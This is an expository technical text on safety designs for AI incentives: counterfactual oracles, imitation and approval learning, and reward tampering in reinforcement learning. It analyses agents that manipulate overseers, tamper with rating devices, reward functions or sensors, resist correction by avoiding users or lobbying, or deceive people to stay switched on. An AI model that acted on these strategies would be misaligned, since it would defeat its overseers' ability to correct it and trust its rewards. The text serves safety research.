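Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring the system only when nobody reads its answer. An oracle here is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. After it answers, a random draw determines what happens next. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues name the two possibilities and show which arrows each one removes:

- **Read mode.** People read the answer, and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever happens. This cuts the arrows into the reward from both the answer and the world.
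- **Reward mode.** Nobody reads the answer. An automatic device stores it, waits for the outcome and computes the reward. This cuts the arrow from the answer to the world.

In read mode, the answer can influence the world, but the world can't influence the reward. In reward mode, the world can influence the reward, but the answer can't influence the world. Neither diagram has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive on the world.

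If we draw a single diagram with the mode as one of its variables, the path reappears, because answers sometimes affect the world and the world sometimes affects the reward. The graphical test would then fail to rule out an incentive. We need to know that the two arrows are never active together, which is a fact about the functions and not about the graph. Armstrong and O'Rourke express it by setting the reward to

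R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 in reward mode and 0 in read mode. Overwriting F with its value under a different answer never changes R. In reward mode F would have been the same, and in read mode the reward is 0 regardless.

The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose a bank would fail with probability 0.3 if there were no forecast. In reward mode, an answer of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while an answer of 0.95 has one of 0.63. The oracle no longer benefits from forecasting disaster, however much panic the forecast would cause if people saw it.

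Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company made its basic profit, which ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, the company made 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the basic profits almost perfectly, but its error on the published predictions never went to zero. For a company with a basic profit of 6, it would predict 6, and publication would raise the actual profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would stay accurate after publication is 10.5, which the network has no incentive to give.

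This is a drawback for investors but can be an advantage for a regulator. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that we want predictions about future risks to turn out wrong because people act on them. A regulator who learns that a bank will probably fail if nobody is warned can step in.

The design restricts what we can ask, because in reward mode something still has to happen that settles the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The question is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. For the same reason, two firms with separate oracles would have to hide their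 answers at the same time. Otherwise each oracle would learn from outcomes that the other had influenced.

Some variants avoid hiding real answers from people. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw a diagram with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and score the system only on the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead hides the answer within the model that the system uses for planning. These designs need a model of what would happen if nobody read the answer. If people always read the answers, nobody can check that model directly against observed outcomes.

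Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read answers that count towards the system's reward, but the system can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. The system still has an incentive to pick a self-fulfilling answer, and the list only limits the harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely possibility could make it likely.

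### Objections to the oracle

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the oracle is a kind of supervised learning. Reward mode is a training episode with an independent label, and read mode is ordinary use. Unlike a standard system, the oracle keeps learning after deployment, and a random draw selects its training questions after it has answered them. Paul Christiano had proposed this kind of selection in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* because training data go out of date and can contain coincidental patterns. If the system can't predict the draw, the questions it trains on can't differ noticeably from those whose answers people use.

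In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the oracle's output might influence the physical device that computes the score. The diagram would then be missing an arrow. Wei Dai replied that a device that only measures the distance between two stored numbers should be much harder to manipulate than a human reader. Christiano added that gradient descent would not push the system towards hacking the device, so the danger was that training might produce a system with some other goal.

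Wei Dai then conceded that part of the problem remained. A system that really wanted its answer to match the label might try to change the label if it found a way out of its confinement. We want a system that minimises the difference between answer and label while ignoring any influence it has on the label, but he thought this was a "rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant argued that an intelligent oracle would predict that a nearly identical successor will face similar questions. The oracle might then use an answer in read mode to help that successor, even though it would get no reward itself. Others replied that a system that optimizes only its current reward has no incentive to do this.

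Researchers disagree about whether training would produce such a system. Wei Dai argued that gradient descent should remove any tendency to sacrifice the current score for later ones. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought that systems that look beyond the current episode might be simpler or easier to find through training. The proof assumes a reward for one question at a time, so it can't settle which of them is right.

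Others in the discussion doubted that the oracle would learn well. If reward mode is rare, the oracle almost always receives zero reward for good and bad answers alike, which might teach it the wrong thing. A simple remedy is to skip the training step whenever people read the answer. One participant also feared that an untrained oracle, answering more or less at random, might produce a message that persuades its readers to release it. Another replied that nothing in the training favours such messages, so the chance of producing one by accident is tiny.

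Wei Dai also warns that a hostile government or another AI system might gain control of the labels in the future. An oracle that foresees this would give whatever answers the new controller will reward, and those answers could harm the people who read them today. The labels would still be independent of the oracle's answers, so the diagram would contain no path through the world and the theorem would still hold.

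## Imitation and approval

Supervised learning can also produce systems that act. Suppose several teams in a company share a computing cluster, and each morning every team's manager decides how many free machines to reserve. Some managers reserve only what their team needs that day. Others reserve every free machine so that no other team has them if their own team needs more later. The company trains a system on records of these decisions to make the reservations.

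The diagram for behavioural cloning is the supervised one, with the state a manager faced as the question and the manager's action as the label:

- recorded state → chosen action → score
- recorded state → recorded action → score

Nobody carries out the chosen action during training, and the next state comes from the records regardless of what the system chooses. So no path leads from the chosen action through the machines to the score, and the theorem rules out an incentive to control the machines.

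### Copied control-seeking

Developers usually have the system output a probability for each action and use the log-loss, which is −log q if the recorded action had probability q. Suppose managers took every free machine in 30% of the recorded cases, and nothing in the recorded states shows which cases these were. A system that gives this action probability q has an expected loss of

−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

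The loss is lowest at q = 0.3, at 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A system that almost never takes everything, with q = 0.05, has a loss of 0.93, so better training brings the system closer to 30%. If the company then lets it act by sampling from its predicted probabilities, it takes every free machine on 30% of mornings.

The managers hoarded machines because they wanted to use them later. The system's loss never depended on who got the machines, so its control over the cluster counts as a side effect, although the other teams wait just as long as they would if that control were instrumental.

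The 30% figure depends on the scoring rule. If the developers instead made the system commit to one action and gave it a point for each exact match, the best policy would be never to hoard, which matches 70% of the records. If managers had hoarded in 70% of cases, the same rule would make the system hoard every time. Under either rule, developers who want less hoarding have to change the records, since lowering the loss won't help.

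Log-loss also doesn't weight decisions by how much depends on them, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. An imitator that can't match every decision may do well on thousands of routine reservations and badly on the few that matter.

How much control an imitator takes should depend on how much its demonstrators took. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that this makes a catastrophe unlikely. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be imitating humans very poorly, and they expect advanced imitators to imitate well.

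Cohen and Hutter reply to several counterarguments, including one from the AI researcher David Krueger. He argues that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner might infer the simpler rule from cases where people happened to act well. The best way to achieve X might then be to take control of everything first. Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner has to fit all its data, and that a rule where people act like perfect optimisers in a few situations and like people in the rest is more complicated than one where they always act like people. They add that even very careful people don't try to take over the world to make sure their work succeeds.

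Another counterargument is that training might produce a network that has its own goal and imitates people only until training ends. Such a network would still need a part that predicts what people do. During training, the part with the goal could only pass those predictions on, and Cohen and Hutter expect gradient descent to replace it with something simpler or more useful. Their expectation is about what training finds, so the theorem can't confirm or refute it.

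Even if the argument is correct on every point, it does not rule out an imitator taking as much control as people do. Nobody has taken over the world, but managers do hoard machines, and a company could run thousands of copies of an AI that imitates one manager.

### Acting without the demonstrator's reasons

An imitator that predicts perfectly can still go wrong once it acts. *Shaking the foundations*, a technical report on sequence models, gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but without access to the prize's location, picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked.

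The same thing can happen with the cluster. Suppose 30% of weeks had a deadline, managers took every machine on each day of those weeks and never at other times, and the records don't mention deadlines. On Monday, the imitator takes every machine with probability 0.3. If it does, its input on Tuesday includes Monday's reservation. In the records, managers who took every machine on Monday always did so again on Tuesday, so the imitator does too, and it continues all week. It hoards as often as the managers did, but 70% of the weeks in which it hoards have no deadline.

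The loss still doesn't depend on what happens to the machines, so this is a faulty inference and not a control incentive. To avoid it, the imitator has to treat its own past actions as interventions. If the imitator reserved the machines itself, the reservation is no evidence of a deadline, just as painting the grass green is no evidence that the sprinkler was on. *Shaking the foundations* concludes that recorded demonstrations alone are not, in general, enough to train a system to do this. Its proposed method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and shows what to do in the situations the imitator's own actions bring about.

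### Interactive imitation

Some imitation methods already use such an expert. The learner acts during training, and a demonstrator labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. This gives the learner labels for states that its own mistakes lead to, which the demonstrator might never have reached. Uesato and colleagues used a version of one such method, DAgger, in which 90% of the training actions came from the learner's policy and 10% from the demonstrator's.

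This adds a path to the diagram:

Monday's action → Tuesday's state → Tuesday's label → Tuesday's score

The theorem now admits an incentive to control Tuesday's state, because the demonstrator may be easier to predict in some states than in others. Suppose a team that took everything on Monday has nothing left to reserve on Tuesday. The demonstrator's label is then always "do nothing", and the learner can predict it with a loss of 0. If the team took only what it needed, Tuesday's label is as uncertain as Monday's, and the lowest possible loss is 0.61. If q is the probability that the learner takes everything on Monday, the expected loss over both days is

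−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q) + 0.61(1 − q)

The total is lowest at about q = 0.45. The learner's prediction for Monday is worse there than at q = 0.3, but Tuesday is easier to predict, so the total falls from 1.04 to 0.99. An imitator that minimised the total would hoard about 50% more often than its demonstrators.

Ordinary training doesn't lead there, for much the same reason as with the published bank forecasts. The developers compute Tuesday's loss in the state that the learner actually reached, and use it to adjust Tuesday's prediction. A random draw determined Monday's action, and the gradient doesn't pass back through the draw. *Shaking the foundations* shows this for a similar method, in which gradients follow direct links in the computation but not links that pass through a sampled action. The third term of the formula therefore has no effect on training, and q settles at 0.3. Reinforcement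 learning on the total loss over both days would restore the term's effect, and q would move towards 0.45.

The learner might also influence the demonstrator. A manager who watches the system hoard machines all week may start recommending hoarding, or may get bored and give every state the same label. Uesato and colleagues suggest that future work study imitation in which the learner's actions can change the demonstrator's behaviour.

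### Adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation, the training method does follow the path through the environment. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a policy to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure. This is the distribution of states and actions that someone meets when following a policy, as *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) explains. For policy π, it is

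ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The first factor is how often the policy chooses action a in state s, which is all that behavioural cloning tries to match. The sum measures how often the policy gets to state s in the first place, and this depends on the consequences of earlier actions.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the objective as minimising

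D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

Here ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence D_JS measures how far apart the two distributions are. The term λH(π) rewards the policy for staying somewhat random.

In practice, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the learner's states and actions from the demonstrator's. The learner gets a reward for confusing it, and uses reinforcement learning to maximise this reward, as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes. The diagram contains the path

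action → next state → discriminator's verdict → reward

so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the environment.

Suppose the managers' teams held the whole cluster on 30% of days, and the learner has so far held it on 10%. If the discriminator's only input is who holds the cluster, and it gets equal numbers of days from each source, its best estimate of the probability that a day came from a manager is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% when one team holds the whole cluster, and 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%, on any other day. Days with the whole cluster therefore earn more reward, so the learner gains from actions that lead to them.

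If another team blocks a behavioural clone's usual request, the clone does whatever its records make likely. An adversarial imitator can raise its reward by finding a way around the block. In the full method, the discriminator also receives actions as input, which discourages actions no manager would take. The imitator may still gain overall if an unusual action leads to enough days that look like a manager's. The same incentive is useful in a driving system, where it rewards steering back into the lane after a mistake.

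The incentive weakens as the learner's behaviour gets closer to the demonstrators'. Once the learner holds the cluster on 30% of days, both probabilities are 50% and neither kind of day earns more. If it held the cluster on half of all days, the reward would favour giving up machines. An adversarial imitator therefore has an incentive to take as much control as its demonstrators had, but no more. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* notes that the learned reward might not correspond to a true one, so the imitator also learns nothing reliable about why the demonstrators wanted the machines.

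### Approval-directed agents

A company that doesn't want a system to copy its managers' hoarding could have an overseer rate the system's actions instead. Paul Christiano proposed an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. He calls such agents approval-directed, and groups them with imitators as "act-based" agents, because both depend on what a person thinks of the next action rather than on a distant goal. A later restatement, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, gives the example of an agent that wouldn't lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to.

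When Everitt, Kumar and colleagues gave act-based agents the same causal structure as supervised learning in 2019, they were treating the overseer's judgement like a label:

- situation → action → approval
- situation → overseer's judgement → approval

The overseer's judgement covers how they would rate each possible action, and the system's choice doesn't change it. The approval score is the only variable downstream of the action, so the theorem rules out an incentive to control the overseer or the cluster.

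Suppose the overseer gives 8 points for reserving what the team needs and 3 for taking everything. The best policy is then never to take everything, even though managers did so in 30% of cases. But if the overseer prefers taking everything and gives it 9 points, the system will take everything every morning. Training on approval replaces the managers' habits with the overseer's judgement, including any control-seeking the overseer favours.

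The overseer also has to anticipate long-term consequences. Uesato and colleagues assume that ratings already account for these, so that a system can do well over time by maximising each rating separately. A system with a myopic objective can then carry out an overseer's long-range plans.

This works only as well as the overseer can judge. To address this limit, Christiano proposes iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In the question-answering version that Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe, weaker systems answer simpler sub-questions, and a person combines their answers into one that can train a stronger system.

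### When actions can influence the overseer

In practice, a person has to form an opinion of an action, and some device has to record the rating. An action might affect either:

- action → overseer's beliefs → approval
- action → rating device → approval

By the theorem, these arrows make instrumental control incentives possible on both the overseer's beliefs and the device. Stuart Russell hypothesized that an advanced AI system would manipulate its overseer for reward, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues interpret as an instrumental control incentive.

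Uesato and colleagues write the rating that the system receives as

observed approval = δ(s, a) + c_s′

where δ(s, a) is the overseer's true rating of action a in state s, and c_s′ is an error that depends on the next state, s′. Suppose an ordinary reservation has a true rating of 8 and causes no error. Another action tampers with the device so that it adds 10 points to every rating from then on. The overseer gives this action only 2, but the system receives 12, so standard reinforcement learning favours tampering. If we keep this action but overwrite the device with its state after an ordinary reservation, the system receives 2. The difference of 10 is the effect of controlling the device. Scoring each action separately doesn't help, because the tampering raises its own score.

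One solution, which Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval, is for the system to send the overseer a description of its proposed action and act only after the overseer has rated it. Tampering then earns 2 points, and an ordinary reservation earns 8.

The developers still have to score each action separately. If they added the ratings over two days, tampering on the first day would earn 2 + 18 = 20 points, compared with 8 + 8 = 16 for two ordinary reservations. The first day's action would again have a path through the device to a rating, because the second day's rating comes after that action.

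Even if the system asks for approval before acting, its description of the action can still influence the rating. A misleading description can raise the rating even if nobody carries out the action. An honest description also works through the overseer's beliefs, so the diagram doesn't distinguish between informing the overseer and misleading them. We can't remove this path without removing the overseer's ability to judge what the system proposes.

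Alternatively, the developers could score actions with a frozen model of past ratings, like the recommender's frozen preference model. This has the same weakness, because if overseers believed misleading descriptions, a model trained on their ratings will predict high approval for such descriptions. Uesato and colleagues prefer decoupled approval, which collects ratings for actions sampled separately from those the system carries out.

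### Scoring tokens and scoring responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers can score each token against existing text or score a finished response, and the two methods create different incentives.

In next-token prediction on fixed text, the model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and the developers score each prediction against the actual token. The model always continues from the document's text, whatever it predicted earlier. This is the behavioural cloning diagram repeated for every token, with no arrow from one prediction to a later score. If 40% of answers in the documents open with "Certainly" and 60% with "I'm not sure", the model scores best by giving these openings probabilities of 40% and 60%. It gains nothing by favouring an opening that makes the rest of the answer easier to predict.

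However, the text is fixed for only one round of training. *Shaking the foundations* considers a language model whose writing ends up in a web corpus, and concludes that retraining on it would only confirm the model's biases. Early outputs can therefore affect later labels, although the next-token gradient does not reinforce them for doing so.

When an overseer rates a whole response, each token the model writes becomes part of what it reads next:

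first token → later tokens → rating

We fix the model's policy for everything after the opening so that we can analyse the opening on its own. Suppose that after "Certainly" the model writes a confident answer, which gets an average rating of 8, and after "I'm not sure" it writes a hedged one, which gets 6. The best opening is then "Certainly", regardless of how often people use it. Suppose also that a response that opens with "Certainly" and continues with the hedged answer gets a rating of 5. Replacing the confident answer with the hedged one then lowers the rating from 8 to 5. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on the later tokens, because the choice of opening can raise the rating by changing the answer that follows.

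Policy-gradient training follows this path. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update is proportional to

rating × Σ_t ∇ log π(token_t | earlier tokens)

The rating of the whole response multiplies the term for every token, including the first. If confident answers get higher ratings, training makes "Certainly" more likely because confident answers tend to follow it.

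We could also draw the whole response as a single decision. The diagram then looks like approval of one action, and the path from early to late tokens is hidden inside the decision node. Scoring one action at a time limits planning to what fits inside an action, so the size of the actions matters. Uesato and colleagues expect developers to collect approval for high-level actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, partly because people find them more natural to judge. They warn that a single high-level action might set off a long series of smaller steps that tampers with the feedback. For example, a coding model's response might contain commands that a computer runs before anyone rates the result. An early token can then affect the rating through any files, tests or programs those commands change.

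## Reward tampering in reinforcement learning

An agent (a system that acts) can gain points by altering the device that records an overseer's ratings. Reinforcement learning on outcomes has the same problem, because something has to compute the reward, usually a program on a nearby computer, and an agent that acts in the world may be able to reach it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021, first released in 2019) use causal influence diagrams to identify which designs make such tampering a way to get reward.

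An agent's observed reward is the reward it receives, while its intended reward is the one that would lead it to do the task its designers have in mind. Reward tampering breaks the connection between the two by changing the process that computes the observed reward. Exploiting a loophole in the reward function is not tampering, because an agent that collects points for something the designers didn't want leaves that process unchanged.

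### A reward function that can change

In a standard Markov decision process, the reward function is fixed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues turn it into a variable, Θ_t, which stands for the reward function in force at time t. The reward is then R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the environment. An action can now affect a later reward in two ways:

- action → later state → reward
- action → later reward function → reward

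The designers want the agent to use the first path. The second path allows an instrumental control incentive on the later reward function, according to the graphical test.

Their running example is a grid with one diamond and two rocks, which the agent can push into a goal area. At each step it receives

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, but by mistake Θ_diamond starts at −1 and Θ_rock at +1. A user standing in the grid swaps the two numbers if the agent passes over the user's square. The agent can also flip either number itself by standing on a particular square.

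An optimal standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area, which earns 3 points per step. If we leave the diamond and rocks where they are but change Θ_diamond to −1, the value it would have had if the agent hadn't changed it, the reward falls from 3 to 1, which confirms the incentive.

This counts as tampering only because someone labelled the two numbers as the reward function and said the agent should not walk around the user or stand on the special squares. Without those labels, the squares would be ordinary parts of the environment and flipping them would be good play. An agent can also tamper with the process that updates the reward function. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update.

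More recent papers argue more strongly that agents have reason to tamper with their rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an action would fix every future reward at its maximum, an optimal agent will take it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the agent would then lose a great deal if people switched it off or undid the change. The possibility of tampering later could therefore give it a reason to deceive people and stay switched on now.

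### Judging the future by the current reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem when he designed programs that could rewrite their own code. His solution was for the agent to predict the states that each plan would lead to, and score them all with the reward function in force now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, the objective changes from

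Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

This removes the arrow from the later reward function to the reward. In the grid, the agent no longer gains by flipping Θ_diamond, because the current reward function still gives −1 for a diamond.

There is another path, because the agent chooses again at every step, using whatever reward function is then in force. If the user corrects the function, the agent will later push the rocks out and bring the diamond in. This gives

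action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward under the current function

An agent that plans for this correction will avoid the user, because its current reward function gives 2 points per step for two rocks in the goal area and −1 for a lone diamond. It therefore keeps the faulty function and collects rocks. Avoiding the user is a form of tampering because it prevents a correction the designers intended. Under assumptions discussed below, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that such an agent's only reason to influence the later reward function is to preserve it. The function can change, as long as whatever is optimal under the later version is also optimal under the current one.

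The designers can remove this path too, by having the agent choose each action as though it would use the current reward function forever. This cuts the arrow from the later reward function to the later action. Passing the user no longer lowers the agent's predicted score, so it has no reason to take a detour. The user corrects the function, and the agent collects diamonds from then on. The drawback is that the agent plans on a false assumption about its own future behaviour.

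Neither agent gains by rewriting its reward function to get easy points, but the first agent, which plans for changes to the function, has an incentive to control it, while the second does not. If we keep the first agent's initial action and replace the later function with the corrected one, the predicted score falls from 2 to −1 per step, so there is an instrumental control incentive. The graphical test finds the path, but it doesn't show whether the agent would gain by changing the function or by protecting it.

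The agent that ignores changes has no reason to resist correction or to seek it. It passes the user in this grid only because the user is on its way. If its shortest route crossed one of the special squares, it would flip a number as a side effect. It also wouldn't protect the reward function from an accident or a vandal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether such protection matters more than letting the user make changes.

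Existing algorithms may already differ in whether the agent accounts for later changes to its behaviour. Q-learning estimates the value of a state from the best action available there, which may make the agent ignore such changes. Some variants of SARSA learn from the action the agent actually takes next, so the agent may plan for them.

Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores only states of the world. The first assumption fails if other people or systems can read the function. The agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The result for the agent that plans for changes also assumes that the function carries no information about the world. Otherwise, the agent might interfere with the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

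### Compensating the agent for a change

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, lets people change the agent's reward function. When they upload a new function, the agent receives a one-time reward equal to the value it could have expected under the old function minus the value it can expect under the new one.

In his example, an agent runs a factory that makes ten cars per step. At first it earns 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. People then decide they don't want petrol cars and upload a new reward function that gives −2 for each. Suppose ten steps remain and we ignore discounting. The agent would have earned 200 points under the old function and will earn 100 under the new one, so it receives 100 extra points and its total is 200 either way.

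Without the compensating reward, the agent gains by lobbying against the update. If it spends a step lobbying, it makes nine petrol cars instead of ten and loses 2 points, but it gains 10 points if this delays the update by one step. The compensating reward removes the gain from delay, and Holtman's agent never lobbies. He proves that it always takes the action it would take if its current reward function were permanent.

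Holtman calls the resulting behaviour "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the agent stops production just before the update so that it can build extra machinery for petrol cars, which it never uses. In another, it skips maintenance on the machinery for electric cars, which breaks when the factory needs it. The designers can add penalties for such behaviour only if they foresee it.

The compensating reward doesn't always stop the lobbying either. Suppose people would wreck the petrol machinery if the factory kept making petrol cars after the update. An agent that plans as though its reward function were permanent predicts this, so it gains by delaying the decision to update. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied when each lobbying step delayed the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps. It did not lobby when it had less power than this, or when it had enough to also stop people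 from wrecking the machinery. The agent has an incentive to control the people's decision because that decision affects the factory through a path that doesn't include the stored reward function.

A diagram doesn't show the effect of the reward adjustment, because the adjustment changes the size of the rewards without removing an arrow. Holtman found that his diagram fitted the agent equally well with or without the adjustment. The graphical test therefore can't confirm that the adjustment works, and he had to prove it from the equations.

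*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) goes further and proposes rewarding the agent for accepting updates. Its method rewards each action separately with the long-term value the action would have if the agent rejected updates, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them. If that value is 20, the agent gets 20 + δ for taking the action and accepting updates, and 20 for taking it and rejecting them. The reward doesn't depend on the next state, so the designers can give it before the agent acts, as in human-in-the-loop approval. But this requires good estimates of the long-term values.

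### Learning a reward the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can't prepare for them. An agent that expects to learn tomorrow whether people want rocks or diamonds would do better to keep both options open today. It could plan for this without resisting correction if its actions had no effect on which reward function it ended up with.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong when an agent's actions affect the reward function it is learning. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue, and the answer determines the child's reward function. If the answer is "banker", the child gets 10 points for reaching a pile of money. If it is "doctor", the child gets 1 point for reaching a stethoscope. The child loses 0.1 points for each step, and until the child asks,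 each reward function has a weight of one half.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask. The optimal policy is to walk to the mother and then to the money, which earns 9.5 points. Going straight to the money would score 0.4 points more by either reward function, but the "banker" function counts in full only once the mother has answered. If both parents would say "doctor", the optimal policy is to ask neither and take the money. This earns an expected 4.9 points, but −0.1 by the reward function that both parents would have named.

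Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the expected reward function is the same under every policy. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a choice under some relabeling of the rewards.

An agent can still have an incentive to tamper with an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a one-half probability that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by making the swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

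To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one reveals what they both think.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In direct learning, the objective is the intended reward function, which the agent never observes. The agent treats what the user says or does only as evidence about that function. This removes the arrow from the user's data to the reward, so the agent can't gain by making the user say "rocks", but it can gain by making the data more informative. In the grid, this leads the agent to visit the user as early as possible, but a more capable agent might interrogate the user by force.

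Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how the user's data depend on the intended reward function. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the intended function. Suppose the agent thinks the intended function is equally likely to reward rocks or diamonds, and its designers have specified that the user's messages are right 90% of the time. After the message "rocks", it assigns 90% to rocks. If the agent has accidentally corrupted the channel so that it always shows "rocks", the message carries no information and the probability should stay at 50%. An agent whose designers didn't allow for this will move to 90% anyway. The agent can also make the opposite error and dismiss an honest correction as uninformative.

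The other approach scores the agent by the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward function that would have been there if it had never been switched on. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent can predict that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it collects them.

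A counterfactual reward removes the arrow from the actual reward function to the score, but it can also exclude genuine corrections. If the user notices a flaw only after watching the agent do something the safe policy would not have done, the correction doesn't affect the score. The agent also needs a causal model of the user to predict how the user would have behaved under the safe policy.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people will replace it. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process without giving the agent a reason to resist.

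### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The path is

action → sensor → observation → reward

Using the current reward function doesn't help here, because the current function also gives full reward for the false reading.

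In the grid version, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and walking to the goal area. If the agent uses the same camera to find its way, it has some reason to keep the view clear. This reason disappears if the reward function uses a separate camera.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give conditions under which manipulating the measurement always beats doing the task. Manipulation must be possible in every state and always earn the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1. Since the agent can manipulate the measurement from the next step onwards whatever it does now, the two choices differ only in their immediate reward. Manipulation therefore earns at least 1 − r more, however little weight the agent gives to later rewards. These conditions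 are strict, since most sensors are not so easy to fool, but a language model that grades its own answers meets them if its grade is its reward.

In principle, a reward function could prevent input tampering if it depended on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, walks right and then stops. But designers who can specify the right actions in such detail could program them directly.

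A more practical idea, from the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans ahead keeps an internal estimate of the state of the world. If the agent has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera, a good estimate gives a low probability to a real diamond being there. A reward function based on this estimate then gives no reward for the picture.

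Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs replaces the direct arrow from observation to reward with observation → belief → reward. A path still leads from the action through the camera to the reward, so the graphical test can't rule out an incentive to tamper with the camera. Whether the agent gains by tampering depends on how accurate its beliefs are and whether the reward function interprets them correctly. The approach also requires observations that at some point reveal whether the agent has done the task. If no camera will ever show the diamond, a model that learns only to predict observations won't predict them any better by keeping track of it.

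The agent might also change the predictive model that produces its beliefs. A model could encode 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), then encode it as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. As before, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues find that an agent that plans for changes to its model may have an incentive to preserve it, while one that ignores them has no incentive to influence it, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

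### Combining the designs

Many of these designs work together. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that at time k maximises

Σ_t R(B_t; Θ_k)

where B_t is the agent's belief at time t according to its current predictive model. It ignores later changes to both the model and the reward function, so it has no incentive to control either. Basing the reward on beliefs deals with false observations, as long as the beliefs are accurate and the reward function can read them.

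Each part of the design needs the agent to know something, or its designers to supply it:

| Design | What the agent must predict | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Current function, planning for changes | Future states, future reward functions and its own later choices | A good reward function from the start |
| Current function, ignoring changes | Future states | A way for people to correct the function |
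| Direct learning | Future states and what the user's data will be | A correct account of how the data depend on what the user wants |
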